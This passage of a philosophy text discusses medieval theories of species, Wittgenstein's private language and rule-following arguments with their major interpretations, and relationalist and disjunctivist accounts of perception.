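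Durand thought that his opponents could not explain how a species represents something without our noticing the species. A painting can represent a sheep, although it is only paint, because we look at it and work out what it shows. If we do not notice the species, it would have to be a perfect likeness, the same in kind as the sheep. But a quality of the mind cannot be the same in kind as a sheep. So either we notice the species, or it does not represent sheep. Brower and Brower-Toland later raised the same difficulty about kinds, apparently independently.

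Hervaeus Natalis, who had taught Durand, answered that the species resembles the sheep in representing it and need not resemble it in nature. This is close to the view that aboutness is basic. Durand had considered such an answer and called it "empty", "frivolous" and a "mere dodge". Saying that a species resembles cats in the sense of representing them doesn't explain why it represents cats and not dogs.

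Durand is right about that, but his dilemma leaves out the possibility that a state nobody notices is about sheep because of what produced it, or because of what it enables a person to do. He does consider effects, but says that an effect makes its cause known only to someone who notices the effect. This is true when a walker infers a fire from smoke, but Durand gives no good reason to think that a state inside the walker must work the same way.

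Durand's own proposal is also limited, because it is about direct perception. The presence of a horse may be enough to explain how a man sees it, but a horse that died last year is not present when he remembers it. Durand therefore needs something more to explain memory and imagination.

### Olivi's veil and Ockham's economy

Olivi attacked inner representations within a generation of Aquinas. Pasnau quotes Olivi's complaint that they "would veil the thing and impede its being attended to". Olivi made a similar objection to Aquinas's inner word, saying that the intellect would know real things in it as if in a mirror.

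A veil hides a face because people see the veil. On the actualizer model nobody sees the species, so it need not hide the horse. Olivi's objection is therefore strong only if Aquinas held something like the object model. Pasnau recognises that either Aquinas had the sophisticated theory that most historians attribute to him, and Olivi and Ockham added relatively little, or Olivi and Ockham had a real insight, and Aquinas's theory was more naive than people suppose. He chooses the second option, though a historian could just as well conclude that Olivi was attacking a view that Aquinas did not hold.

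Ockham thought that species were superfluous, an objection that does not depend on their forming a veil between the perceiver and the world. When a man begins to see a truck, his sight enters a new state, and no species seems to be needed to produce that state. Pasnau treats this objection as part of Ockham's wider effort to eliminate unnecessary forms. Ockham also held, for example, that a thing's shape is just the arrangement of its parts.

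O'Callaghan answers that without species we cannot say why one act of understanding is about a tree and another about a dog. But on his account the species is hardly more than the condition of the intellect in that act. Ockham can agree that the two acts differ, and say that each is about its object without needing a species to make it so. He and O'Callaghan would then disagree about little except whether to use the word "species". A defender of the actualizer model disagrees with Ockham more substantially, but must explain what the species adds to the act.

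### Species in the air

If the horse produces a species in the air, which produces another nearer the eye, Aquinas has to explain why the girl sees the horse and not one of the nearer causes. Ockham avoided the question by denying that there are species in the air and accepting that a horse can act on an eye at a distance. Few people now would accept such action at a distance, and anyone who explains vision by light has to answer the same question.

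For Brower and Brower-Toland, a species is about the horse even while it is in the air, which has no knowledge. A letter in a postbag can also be about a horse, but it gets its meaning from people who read and write, whereas the species would be about the horse without depending on anyone.

The air is easiest to account for if species represent nothing, since it has then simply changed in a way that lets it pass on the colour. On any reading, we still need to know what an eye has that the air lacks. Aquinas answers that the eye belongs to an animal with the power of sight, which seems correct but doesn't explain the power itself.

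### What each reading keeps

Aquinas does not accept representations as objects in Locke's full sense on any of these readings. Pasnau's comes closest, because he thinks the mind grasps the species, although what we see is the horse, not the species. Perler allows this grasping only in a weak sense.

Most of the readings keep representations as means in Aquinas's theory. Panaccio explains these representations by structure, while Brower and Brower-Toland leave their aboutness unexplained. O'Callaghan rejects the word "representation", but on his reading the species still determines what an act of understanding is about without the thinker attending to it, which is very nearly what a representation as means does. Only Haldane's identity of form and the assimilation reading remove such representations altogether, and both are hard to reconcile with what Aquinas wrote.

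Species also resemble scientific posits because Aquinas infers them from the fact that people know things and does not claim to observe them. Ockham's question, whether we could explain as much without them, is therefore the right one to raise. If species are simply about things by nature, positing them does not help explain how thought can be about anything.

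## Wittgenstein's argument against a private language

Locke and Aquinas disagreed about whether people perceive something in their own minds before they perceive a horse, but neither doubted that a single mind could contain something that stood for a horse, whatever anyone else said or did. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) questioned that assumption in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The book consists of short numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imaginary opponent.

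In one group of remarks, Wittgenstein asks whether a person could give a word its meaning by attaching it to a sensation that only that person knows about. In an earlier group, he asks how any picture, formula or signpost, in the mind or outside it, settles what counts as using it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* notes that he never used the phrase "private language argument" and that a few commentators doubt that the remarks on sensations contain a single argument. Some readers think he meant to prove that a private language is impossible, others that he meant to show that nobody has explained what one would be. But his central example, a diary, is easy to set out as premises and a conclusion, and most critics have treated it that way.

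### What makes a language private

In §243 Wittgenstein imagines a language whose words refer to "what only the speaker can know", his immediate sensations, so that no one else could understand it. A secret code is different because its words refer to things that other people can know about, so somebody could break it even if nobody ever does. Samuel Pepys, for example, kept his diary in shorthand, and scholars later read it.

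The speech of a lone castaway isn't private in this sense either. Wittgenstein describes people who talk only to themselves, and says an explorer who watched and listened might learn to translate their language and so predict what they would do. If a child grew up alone on an island and invented a word for parrots, a visitor could learn it by noticing when she used it.

Ordinary words for sensations aren't private, since children learn them together with things that others can see and hear. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations, and later sentences, to use in place of crying. Wittgenstein's opponent objects that only he himself can know whether he is really in pain. Wittgenstein answers that, as people normally use the word "know", others very often know when he is in pain. He also recalls a man who struck himself on the chest and insisted that nobody else could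 have *this* pain. Wittgenstein replies that stressing the word "this" does not establish what would make two people's pains the same or different.

To imagine a private language, we have to imagine a sensation with no natural expression. The man who has it does not groan, scratch or wince, so nobody watching him could learn to connect a word with it.

### The diary

In §258 a man wants to record each return of a certain sensation. He concentrates on it, writes the sign "S", and from then on writes "S" in his calendar on every day that he has it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

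1. The man cannot define "S" in words that others understand. He can define it only by concentrating on the sensation while he writes the sign.
2. A definition settles which later uses of a sign are correct.
3. So if he has defined "S", there must be a difference between remembering its connection with the sensation correctly and only seeming to.
4. Nothing in his situation makes this difference. All he has later is the impression that the same sensation has come back.
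5. If "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", no use of "S" is either correct or incorrect.
6. So he has not defined "S".

The natural objection to step 4 is that the original sensation makes the difference, since "S" is correct when the man has that sensation again and incorrect when he has another.

Wittgenstein had already discussed defining words by pointing at things. Suppose a woman points at a grey kettle and says "This is a blick". She might be naming the kettle, its colour, its shape or the metal. A pupil who knows that she is teaching him colours will understand, because he already knows how colour words are used. The diarist has no such background to rely on. Concentrating on an ache, like pointing at the kettle, doesn't settle what he is naming. It might be the ache's dullness, its strength, its place in his body, or unpleasant feelings in general. Nor can he add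 that he means this kind of *sensation*, because, as Wittgenstein points out in §261, "sensation" is a word of the common language and he needs a justification for using it that everyone understands.

### The timetable and the manometer

The diarist might try to check his memory. In §265 the opponent observes that people do check one memory against another. For example, a traveller unsure when his train leaves can recall how a page of the timetable looked. Wittgenstein replies that this confirms nothing unless the remembered page can itself be right or wrong. Otherwise the traveller is like someone who buys "several copies of today's morning paper" to make sure it printed the truth.

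The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this objection is not about the unreliability of memory. The traveller's memory, however bad, can be right or wrong about a printed page. The question about the diarist is whether he ever connected "S" with a kind of sensation at all. If he didn't, seeming to remember that he did cannot create the connection afterwards.

In §270 Wittgenstein gives "S" a use. The man discovers that whenever he has the sensation, a manometer shows that his blood pressure is rising, and he can now report a rise without the instrument. It no longer matters whether he identifies the sensation correctly, because his reports would be just as useful if he regularly got it wrong. Wittgenstein compares the inner identification to a knob that looks as if it adjusts a machine but is "a mere ornament". "S" might now mean the sensation of rising blood pressure, or rising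 blood pressure itself, and either way other people can understand it.

A defender of private meaning could say that the best explanation of the man's success is that the same sensation keeps returning and he keeps recognising it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but his doctor could also form it and test it, for instance by numbing a nerve and seeing whether the man's reports became less accurate. In that case "S" refers to something that other people can find out about.

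### The beetle in the box

Philosophers often say that we each learn what pain is only from our own case. In §293 Wittgenstein asks us to imagine that everyone has a box with something in it called a "beetle". People can look only into their own boxes, and they all say they know what a beetle is only from looking at theirs. The boxes might hold different things, the things might keep changing, and some boxes might be empty. If "beetle" still has a use in these people's language, it is not the name of what is in the box.

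Wittgenstein argues that *if* we treat a word for a sensation as the name of a private object, then "the object drops out of consideration as irrelevant". He rejects that treatment of the word, so he is not denying that pains exist, although some readers have thought he is. When his opponent asks him to admit that there is a difference between pain behaviour with pain and pain behaviour without it, he replies that no difference could be greater.

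The beetle comparison works only because the beetles do nothing. If they bit their owners and made them yelp, the contents of the boxes would greatly affect how people used the word "beetle". Pain does make people yelp, which Wittgenstein can accept because he thinks children first learn the word "pain" through such reactions. The comparison therefore counts against private objects only if they make no difference to what anyone does.

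In §272 Wittgenstein allows that some people might have one visual impression of red things and others a different one, although nobody could ever verify it. The beetle example suggests that this difference would not affect what "red" means. It doesn't show that everyone has the same impression.

### What the diary lacks

Commentators disagree about why the diarist fails. Norman Malcolm, in an influential 1954 review, thought the diarist fails because he cannot find out whether he is using "S" correctly. Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked this version of the argument in *Private Languages* (1964). She argued that it relies on a form of the verification principle, since it assumes that a sign names a kind of thing only if it is possible to find out whether something belongs to that kind. Most philosophers have given up that principle, because a sentence such as "Caesar blinked an even number of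 times on the day he died" makes sense, and is either true or false, even though nobody can find out which.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), found a much more general problem. Suppose a man has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks him for 68 + 57. He answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he had always meant *quus*, a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. His past sums fit both functions. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about the man makes it true that he meant addition. On Kripke's account, all that remains is that other people will say he means addition if he passes their tests. The speaker of a private language has nobody to test him, so on this account he cannot mean anything by his words.

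This has a serious drawback as an account of Wittgenstein. It starts from the paradox in §201 of the *Investigations*, that any action can be made to accord with a rule, but Wittgenstein says in the next paragraph that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the diary would be superfluous on Kripke's account, because he has ruled out private language before reaching it. Appealing to other people also seems to help less than one might expect, because a sceptic who doubts whether one man meant addition can raise the same doubt about a million people, whose past sums are also finite in number.

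Whether language needs a community is a separate dispute, and both sides can quote Wittgenstein. He calls following a rule a custom, and says there could not have been only one occasion on which only one person followed a rule. But that doesn't rule out a castaway who follows a rule on many occasions. John Canfield suggested a compromise by comparing language to chess, which is essentially a game for two although a person can play it alone. Language might likewise be essentially social even if a child alone on an island could invent one.

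Kenny, who named the homunculus fallacy, moved the discussion from truth to meaning. As he reads §258, the diarist has to remember what "S" means, and it does not matter whether he will always apply it truly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kenny did not go far enough, because he still treats the difficulty as one about memory. It examines what the diarist means when he writes "S" for the second time. If he means "the sensation I have now", then this sensation gives "S" its meaning, and the entry cannot be false. If he means "the sensation I called 'S' before", he assumes that he did call a sensation "S", which is the point in dispute.

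Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in their commentaries on the book, also conclude that "S" never had a meaning. They point out that a colour chart can explain the word "red" because people can hold other things up against it, whereas nobody can hold Tuesday's sensation up against Monday's. This seems to me the best reading of the diary, and it does not depend on distrust of memory or on the verification principle. But critics have asked why the diarist cannot recognise the sensation without a sample, as we often recognise a shade of red without a chart.

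### Does a definition need a check?

In a 1954 symposium called *Can There Be a Private Language?*, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out that every check comes to an end. The traveller goes to the station to see whether he remembered the timetable correctly, but he then has to recognise the figures on the page. If he checks them by asking the clerk, he has to recognise the clerk's words. Unless he can recognise something without a further check, he never finishes checking anything. Ayer saw no reason why the diarist shouldn't recognise a sensation in this way.

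Ayer is right that a meaningful use of a word does not always require an actual check. A defender of Wittgenstein might reply that a check need only be possible. The traveller could ask someone else or wait to see when the train leaves, but the diarist has no comparable way to check. This reply brings back Thomson's objection, since we would need a reason to think that a word has no meaning if nobody can check its use.

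A definition needs a difference between correct and incorrect uses that doesn't depend on how things seem to the speaker. Neither Ayer nor Thomson has refuted this requirement, because it can be met even if nobody can find out which uses are correct. Ayer could reply that the diarist's sensations supply the difference, since today's sensation either is or isn't of the same kind as Monday's, whatever the diarist thinks.

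But two sensations can be the same in one respect and different in another. Suppose Monday's ache was dull and in the left knee, and today's is dull and in the right elbow. Concentrating on Monday's ache did not settle whether the dullness or the location matters for "S".

I think Ayer's best answer is that human beings naturally group some sensations together. Perhaps the diarist was bound to take "S" as a word for dull aches wherever they occur, just as a child who touches a hot stove doesn't have to decide in what respect other hot things resemble it. This could well be true, and it would give "S" a meaning that he had not chosen by concentrating. But it would be a fact about how people are made, which psychologists could discover. So it allows for a sensation that only one man happens to know about, but not for one that only he could know about.

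Several critics think this is enough to defeat the argument. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, holds that the reasoning in §258 is not cogent and that languages that are private only by accident strengthen the case against it. Someone with an ache that no existing instrument can detect is, for now, in much the same position as the diarist, yet it would be odd to say that his word for the ache means nothing until an instrument can detect it. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, considers three interpretations of the argument and thinks none succeeds.

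In his 1954 review of the *Investigations*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson described a simpler case. A man might be struck by the return of a sensation and make a habit of marking each occurrence. Nothing seems to prevent this. But a regular reaction to a sensation need not be a word for it, just as goose pimples are not a word for cold. Wittgenstein says in §260 that a note has a function. The man's marks would have one if he looked back over them, noticed that they followed meals with cheese, and gave up cheese. A doctor who read the calendar could then learn what the marks were for.

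The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that concentrating on a sensation and producing a sign does not by itself give the sign a meaning. The diary example leaves open whether a solitary speaker could give it one with the help of his natural reactions and other activities.

### Locke and Russell on naming

Even the narrower conclusion is a problem for Locke. In Book III of the *Essay* he says that words, in their primary meaning, stand for nothing but ideas in the mind of the person who uses them. He also thinks that nobody can define the name of a simple idea, such as "white", by using other words. A person has to have the idea and attach the name to it, which is very close to what the diarist does.

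Locke could answer that parents teach the word "white" by showing a child snow and milk, which regularly cause the idea of white. Children surely do learn the word this way, but then they learn its use from the snow and milk rather than from the idea. Locke himself comes near to saying so. He supposes that a violet might produce in one man the idea that a marigold produces in another, and remarks that both men would still distinguish the flowers and name them correctly. Their ideas are like the beetles in Wittgenstein's example, which could differ from person to person without affecting how people use the word "beetle". If people can agree about which flower is blue while having different ideas, it is hard to see why "blue" should stand primarily for the idea.

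Bertrand Russell openly accepted private meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his 1918 lectures, where he says that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would be very largely private to one speaker. He thought that a real name can stand only for something its user is directly acquainted with, such as a patch of white in his visual field, and that understanding the name requires only that acquaintance. Wittgenstein probably had Russell in mind. The diarist is directly acquainted with his sensation but still hasn't settled what "S" means.

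The argument also applies to sceptics like Hume, who assume they can describe their own perceptions while doubting that anything else exists. If they learned the words for those perceptions from other people, in a world of physical objects, they can't take for granted that they would understand those words even if there were no other people or objects. This makes their starting point look less secure, though it doesn't prove that physical objects exist.

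This argument does not apply to inner states that nobody names. A dog can have a toothache without naming it. The girl in Aquinas's account does not name her species of a horse, and a psychologist's rat does not name its map of the maze. Wittgenstein therefore needs his other line of argument to challenge representations as means.

### Pictures, formulas and signposts

When somebody hears and understands the word "cube", a picture of a cube may come before his mind. In §139 Wittgenstein asks how the picture could settle what the hearer should call a cube. If the hearer calls a triangular prism a cube, this seems not to fit the picture, but it is easy to think of a method of projection, a way of matching lines in a drawing to edges of a solid, by which the picture does fit the prism. Wittgenstein also describes a drawing of an old man with a stick on a steep path. We see him walking up, but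 the drawing would look the same if he were sliding down.

Adding the method of projection to the picture doesn't settle how to apply it. A man might imagine two cubes joined by lines that show how one maps onto the other, but that is another picture that he could apply in more than one way. Wittgenstein remarks that it makes no difference whether the picture is in the man's imagination or on paper in front of him.

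Formulas have the same limitation. In §151 someone writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and an onlooker realises that the *n*th number is *n*² + *n* − 1, so the next is 41. The numbers written so far also fit a longer formula:

*n*² + *n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)

For the first five places, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra part is zero too. At the sixth place the extra part equals 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120, and the next number is 161. Even if the shorter formula occurs to the onlooker, he may not know how to use it. Another pupil in the book has learned to add 2 repeatedly, but after 1000 he writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is doing the same as before.

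We can set out the regress like this:

1. A sign settles what to do only under an interpretation.
2. An interpretation is a further sign, which replaces the original one or is added to it.
3. So the interpretation also settles what to do only under another interpretation, and so on without end.
4. If that were so, nobody could ever follow a sign correctly or incorrectly.
5. But people do follow signposts, and sometimes they misread them.
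6. So step 1 is false.

Wittgenstein says that "every interpretation hangs in the air together with what it interprets", and concludes in §201 that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". A walker turns left at a signpost because he has learned to react to signposts this way and because there is a custom of using them. If someone keeps asking him why he goes where the arrow points, he will soon run out of reasons but will still turn left.

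Reid's regress about awareness depended on the claim that a person perceives an inner object, so a defender of inner representations could escape it by denying that anyone perceives them. That reply does not stop the regress of interpretations. A picture in the brain that resembles a cube could also fit a prism, whether or not anyone notices the picture. So if a representation as means is about cubes, that cannot be only because it resembles them.

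Brower and Brower-Toland think Aquinas held that a species is about horses by its very nature. Someone with this view can reply that the species isn't a sign and needs no interpretation. Wittgenstein is suspicious of this sort of answer. In §193 he discusses our habit of talking as if a machine already contained all its future movements, although the parts of any real machine can bend, break or melt. When we talk this way, we are thinking of a diagram of the machine, which we have learned to read in a certain way. In §197 he asks what "super-rigid connection" could join an intention to play chess with all the rules of chess, and says that we find the connection in the list of rules, chess lessons and everyday play. This doesn't refute the view about species, but it suggests looking for the connection outside the mind.

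The regress is also no problem for theories on which an inner state has its content because of what caused it or how the creature uses it. The map in the rat's brain guides the rat to the food without an interpreter having to consult it. These theories share Wittgenstein's view that a sign's meaning depends on what happens around it, but they explain that meaning by causes and functions rather than customs.

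### Expecting a bang

Wittgenstein also asks how a thought can be about its object. In §442 a man sees somebody aim a gun and says that he expects a bang, and then the gun goes off. Wittgenstein asks whether the bang was already somehow in the man's expectation. It seems that it must have been, since the bang is exactly what he expected, yet there had been no noise. If the bang was quieter than he expected, we don't conclude that there was a louder one in his mind.

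In 1921, Russell proposed that a desire is an uncomfortable state whose object is whatever makes the discomfort stop. Wittgenstein objected in a manuscript that if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, this theory would imply that he had wanted the punch. He says more mildly in §441 that an event can stop a wish without fulfilling it. The same objection could undermine any theory that identifies what a state is about with its usual effect.

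In §445, Wittgenstein suggests that an expectation and its fulfilment meet in language. A man who expects a bang describes his expectation as "there will be a bang" and the event as "there was a bang". We use the same expression for both, and nothing has to pass from the future event into his mind or stand in for it there. In §429 he treats false statements similarly. If someone wrongly says that a kettle is red, red is the colour it isn't. The false statement and the correction use "red" in the same sense, and neither requires anything red to exist nearby.

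This deals well with absent and non-existent things. Wittgenstein notes in §462 that he can look for a man who isn't there but cannot hang a man who isn't there. If looking for a man required him to be somewhere, he would have to be somewhere even if he did not exist. Le Verrier was looking for a planet inside Mercury's orbit. We know this from his writings, his calculations and where he told observers to point their telescopes. Neither the planet nor a mental substitute for it has to exist for it to be true that he was looking for one.

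In the second part of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. On this view, if a man pictures his kettle and someone else owns an identical one, no feature of his mental image makes it an image of his own. We have to look at the circumstances, such as which kitchen he has just left and what he would say if we asked him.

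The *Investigations* does not explain how aboutness came to exist in a world of things like stones and kettles, which are not about anything. Wittgenstein does explain that an expectation always seems to match its object perfectly because we use the same form of words to identify both. But those words must already have meaning. In §432 he asks what gives life to a sign that seems dead in itself, and answers that it lives in its use. The uses he describes, however, are often activities such as teaching, giving orders and making reports, which are themselves about things.

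Wittgenstein would probably have said that this demand is confused. In §208 he describes teaching a child the word "same" through examples, exercises and encouragement, and insists that this is not circular, because the teacher never uses the word to explain itself. That seems right for the child. But the teacher already has the concept, so the description shows how people pass on aboutness, not how they first came to have it.

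Animals raise a further difficulty. A dog that hears a key in the lock runs to the door and seems disappointed when a stranger comes in. It apparently expected its owner, but it has no language to connect the expectation with what would fulfil it. Wittgenstein can appeal to the dog's behaviour, and he does allow that a dog can believe its master is at the door. But the more he relies on untaught behaviour, the less he can say that aboutness depends on shared customs.

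### Fodor's reply

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an innate inner code with something like words and a grammar. On this view, when a woman tells her husband that the kettle is boiling, she translates a sentence of this code into English, and he translates the English back into the code. This sounds like Locke's account of communication, and Fodor responded to Wittgenstein's argument against a private language.

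Fodor replied that the language of thought isn't private in the sense of §243. Its terms do not refer to sensations that only the thinker can know about. The term for kettles refers to kettles, and a scientist might in principle find out which brain state it is. The thinker doesn't define these terms by concentrating on something, and doesn't have to remember what they mean. On Fodor's view, he uses them consistently because of how his nervous system is built, just as a computer runs programs in its machine language because of how engineers built it, not because it has looked up the instructions.

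This is a good answer to the diary example. The comparison with a computer also stops the regress of interpretations in much the same way as Wittgenstein does. The computer reacts to an instruction without interpreting it, as a person trained to follow signposts reacts to one.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of what enables the terms to refer to public things, and being built in a certain way does not settle this. Suppose that a man's inner term for kettles also becomes active when he sees a teapot in bad light. We want to say he has made a mistake. But his nervous system was built in a way that makes it react like this, so the term might just as well mean "kettle, or teapot in bad light". Wittgenstein's machine whose parts can bend presents the same problem, since we cannot tell from its actual movements which ones are breakdowns. Fodor shows that an inner language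 is possible, but he still needs a theory of what makes its terms about one thing and not another. He spent much of his later career looking for one.

### Wittgenstein's Thomist readers

Philosophers who followed Wittgenstein often took Aristotle and Aquinas to be opposed to Wittgenstein's view. O'Callaghan (1999) explains in *Concepts, Beings, and Things in Contemporary Philosophy and Thomas Aquinas* that they thought the opening of Aristotle's *De Interpretatione*, which relates words to things by way of the mind, contained a bad theory of meaning based on mental representations. Putnam was one of the most forceful of these critics.

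But three philosophers close to Wittgenstein's work, Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and Kenny, admired Aquinas. Anscombe was Wittgenstein's pupil and translated the *Investigations* into English. She and Geach, her husband, were Catholics, and Kenny had trained as a priest in Rome. They found in both Aquinas and Wittgenstein the view that thinking is something a person does, and that we should not explain it by placing a further object before the person's mind.

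Geach's *Mental Acts* (1957) attacks what he calls abstractionism, the doctrine that we acquire a concept by attending to a feature that several experiences share and ignoring the rest. He objects that a person who learns the word "not" cannot have picked out a feature of notness in his experience. Abstractionism resembles Wittgenstein's diary example, since in both attention is supposed to create a meaning. Geach denied that Aquinas was an abstractionist, because the agent intellect does not find the concept of a horse ready-made in what the senses deliver. Geach took concepts to be abilities that people exercise in judging, and he explained judging by analogy with saying something aloud. This analogy owes something to Wittgenstein, but it also recalls Aquinas's inner word.

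Anscombe, in *The Intentionality of Sensation* (1965), treats the object of a thought or perception as a matter of grammar. In her example, a hunter aims at a dark patch among the leaves, which he takes for a stag but which is really his father. "A stag" correctly answers the question of what he was aiming at, because it gives the description under which he aimed, not the name of a mental stag. The answer therefore also shows how a state can present a thing under only one aspect. In *Intention* (1957), she took from Aquinas the idea that a person's practical knowledge of what he is doing helps to bring about what he knows, whereas other knowledge depends on things that are already so.

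In *Aquinas on Mind* (1993) Kenny interprets the agent intellect as the uniquely human ability to acquire concepts from experience, which he connects closely with the ability to learn a language. This interpretation makes Aquinas much easier for a modern reader to accept, but it probably also makes him seem more like Wittgenstein than he was.

Aquinas and Wittgenstein differ most over what makes a girl's thought a thought about horses. Aquinas held that her intellect has received the form of a horse, and that the spoken word expresses what she has already understood. Wittgenstein held that she has mastered a word in a practice she shares with other people, and that in most cases her understanding amounts to this mastery. Aquinas also believed that angels, which have no bodies and no need of speech, understand horses through intelligible species that God gave them when he created them. Wittgenstein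 tied talk of minds to the behaviour of living beings, and he could hardly have made sense of a thought that nothing could express.

A Thomist and a follower of Wittgenstein may also disagree about the people who believed that whales were fish. The Thomist will say that these people were wrong about the nature of whales. The follower of Wittgenstein has to look at how they used the word "fish". If they applied it to anything that swam in the sea, they were right about whales, and zoologists later changed the word's meaning. But they were wrong by their own standards if they would have stopped calling whales fish on learning that whales breathe air and suckle their young. This does not make truth a matter of majority opinion, because once the word has a settled use, whether whales are fish depends on what whales are like. In §241 the opponent asks whether human agreement decides what is true,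 and Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, not in their opinions.

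## Perception and action explained without inner content

Wittgenstein argued that a picture in the mind cannot by itself determine what a thought is about. Some philosophers of perception go further and deny that seeing a kettle involves any inner state with content. Some roboticists and cognitive scientists hold much the same view of action: a woman who steps round a puddle needs good eyes and practised legs, but no inner state that represents, correctly or incorrectly, where the puddle is. They all reject representations as the means by which we perceive and act, and the boldest also reject them as theoretical posits.

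### Seeing as a relation

*Relationalism*, or naive realism, is the view that seeing a kettle consists in a relation to that kettle. The kettle is part of the experience as well as a cause of it, as both people are part of a handshake, so nobody could have that experience without the kettle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009, revised July 2026) sets out three philosophers' reasons for believing this.

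John Campbell starts from thoughts such as "that kettle is mine". To have this thought, a person must know which thing "that" refers to, and Campbell thinks that seeing the kettle gives them this knowledge. If seeing were a conceptual representation of the kettle, it would presuppose the ability to think about the kettle, which it is supposed to explain, and Campbell thinks a representation without concepts could not explain that ability at all. He therefore takes seeing to be a relation between a person, a standpoint and an object. He includes the standpoint because a person always sees a kettle from somewhere and could see the same one from elsewhere. Critics doubt that conscious experience is what provides knowledge of what "that" refers to.

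M. G. F. Martin appeals to what experience seems like, and tests his view on visual imagination. He thinks visualising an apple is imagining seeing one. If seeing only represented an apple, a person should be able to imagine the experience while leaving open whether the imagined scene contains an apple. But the visualised apple seems to be there. Some opponents reply that the apple is there only because the person supposes it is.

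Bill Brewer thinks relationalism best fits the common-sense belief that tables and trees are as they are whether or not anyone sees them. He also uses it to explain illusions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Brewer argues that the lines resemble, in ways that matter to vision, lines that really are unequal. A viewer who judges them unequal makes an understandable mistake about things he sees perfectly well.

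### Travis and the lemon

Charles Travis argues more directly against content. In *The Silence of the Senses* (2004), he holds that nothing in perceptual experience represents things as being a certain way. On his view, when we see a lemon, perception makes us aware of the lemon, and we decide what to make of it.

Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, reconstructs one of his arguments. Its target is the view that experience presents a perceiver with a claim about the world, which she can recognise and then accept or reject:

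1. If visual experience had such content, the perceiver could recognise that content from how things look.
2. In one sense, how a thing looks is a matter of what it resembles. A lemon looks like a wax lemon, a lemon-shaped soap and a hollow lemon skin, so its look does not select one content from among these.
3. In another sense, "it looks as if there is a lemon" reports what the evidence suggests. This does select one content, but it depends on more than vision. A man may take the same yellow object for a lemon in a kitchen and for soap in a chemist's shop.
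4. No third kind of look is both purely visual and specific enough.
5. So visual experience has no such content.

A defender of content could try to find the missing third kind of look. It seems easier to deny the first premise, because a state might present a lemon to a woman without her being able to tell, from the experience alone, exactly what content the state has. Travis argues separately against views of this kind. But the argument from looks does not apply to representation as means, since a subject need not be aware of such a state. Wilson adds that Travis allows unconscious representations in the visual system, so Travis does not reject representations as posits either.

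### The argument from hallucination

The argument from changing appearances assumed that whenever something looks small, the viewer is aware of something small. The argument from hallucination needs no such assumption:

1. A feverish man can seem to see a kettle on a bare table and be unable to tell, by reflecting on his experience, that he is not seeing one.
2. His experience does not consist in a relation to a kettle, because there is no kettle.
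3. If he could not tell his experience apart from an experience of seeing a kettle, the two are of the same kind.
4. So seeing a kettle does not consist in a relation to a kettle either.

*Disjunctivists* deny the third premise. They hold that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of state, even when the person cannot tell which one they are in. Their name comes from J. M. Hinton, who proposed in 1967 that "I seem to see a kettle" amounts to a disjunction: either I see a kettle, or I am having the illusion of seeing one. On this reading, the sentence does not report an experience common to both cases. When asked how a person could confuse two states with nothing in common, Hinton replied that the two states might only seem to have something in common.

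Paul Snowdon, himself a disjunctivist, noticed that the disjunctive form of the sentence proves little. "She wrote down either 2 or an odd prime number" is a disjunction, but it amounts to "she wrote down a prime number", which describes a single kind of number. Hinton therefore shows that ordinary talk does not commit us to an experience common to perception and illusion, but he does not show that no such experience exists.

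Howard Robinson supports the third premise with an argument about causes. A neuroscientist could, in principle, produce in a man's brain exactly the activity that occurs when he sees a kettle. The same immediate cause should have the same immediate effect, so the man should have the same experience. Relationalists reply that the kettle is part of the experience of seeing it, as well as a distant cause. Similarly, two presses may print identical sheets, but only one sheet is a banknote, because being a banknote depends on who issued it.

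Moran, in *Naïve Realism, Hallucination, and Causation*, thinks this reply is incomplete. Suppose the neuroscientist stimulates the man's brain while a real kettle happens to stand in front of him. The kettle and the brain activity are both present, yet the man is hallucinating. Relationalists must therefore also require that the kettle cause the experience in the normal way.

### Screening off

In a second causal argument, seeing a kettle does require a kettle, but *hallucinating* one seems to require nothing outside the brain. If so, whatever brain activity produces in a feverish man who hallucinates a kettle, the same activity also produces in a man who sees one. The man who sees the kettle would then also have an experience of the hallucinatory kind. If that experience is enough to explain what the hallucination is like for the feverish man, and why he reaches for the handle, it is enough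 to explain the same things about the other man. The common experience would then "screen off" the second man's relation to the kettle, meaning that the relation would add nothing to the explanation.

Martin, who raised this problem for his own view, answers that such a hallucination has no character beyond being indistinguishable, by reflection, from seeing a kettle. Both men's experiences have this property, but what it explains depends on what seeing explains. A forged note buys coffee because the cashier cannot tell it from a real one, and it would buy nothing if real notes bought nothing. So real money still helps explain why forgeries work.

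The comparison with a forgery makes Martin's answer attractive, but a forgery is a piece of paper whose own properties explain why it fools cashiers. Martin refuses to explain hallucination in a similar way, because a positive account would bring back the screening-off problem. Susanna Siegel objects that a dog cannot reflect on its experiences, so it cannot distinguish a hallucinated tomato from anything by reflection. That inability does not explain why the dog is hallucinating a tomato and not a bone. Martin replies that he means what reflection as such could reveal, not what a particular dog can find out, but it is hard to know what this means for a creature that never reflects.

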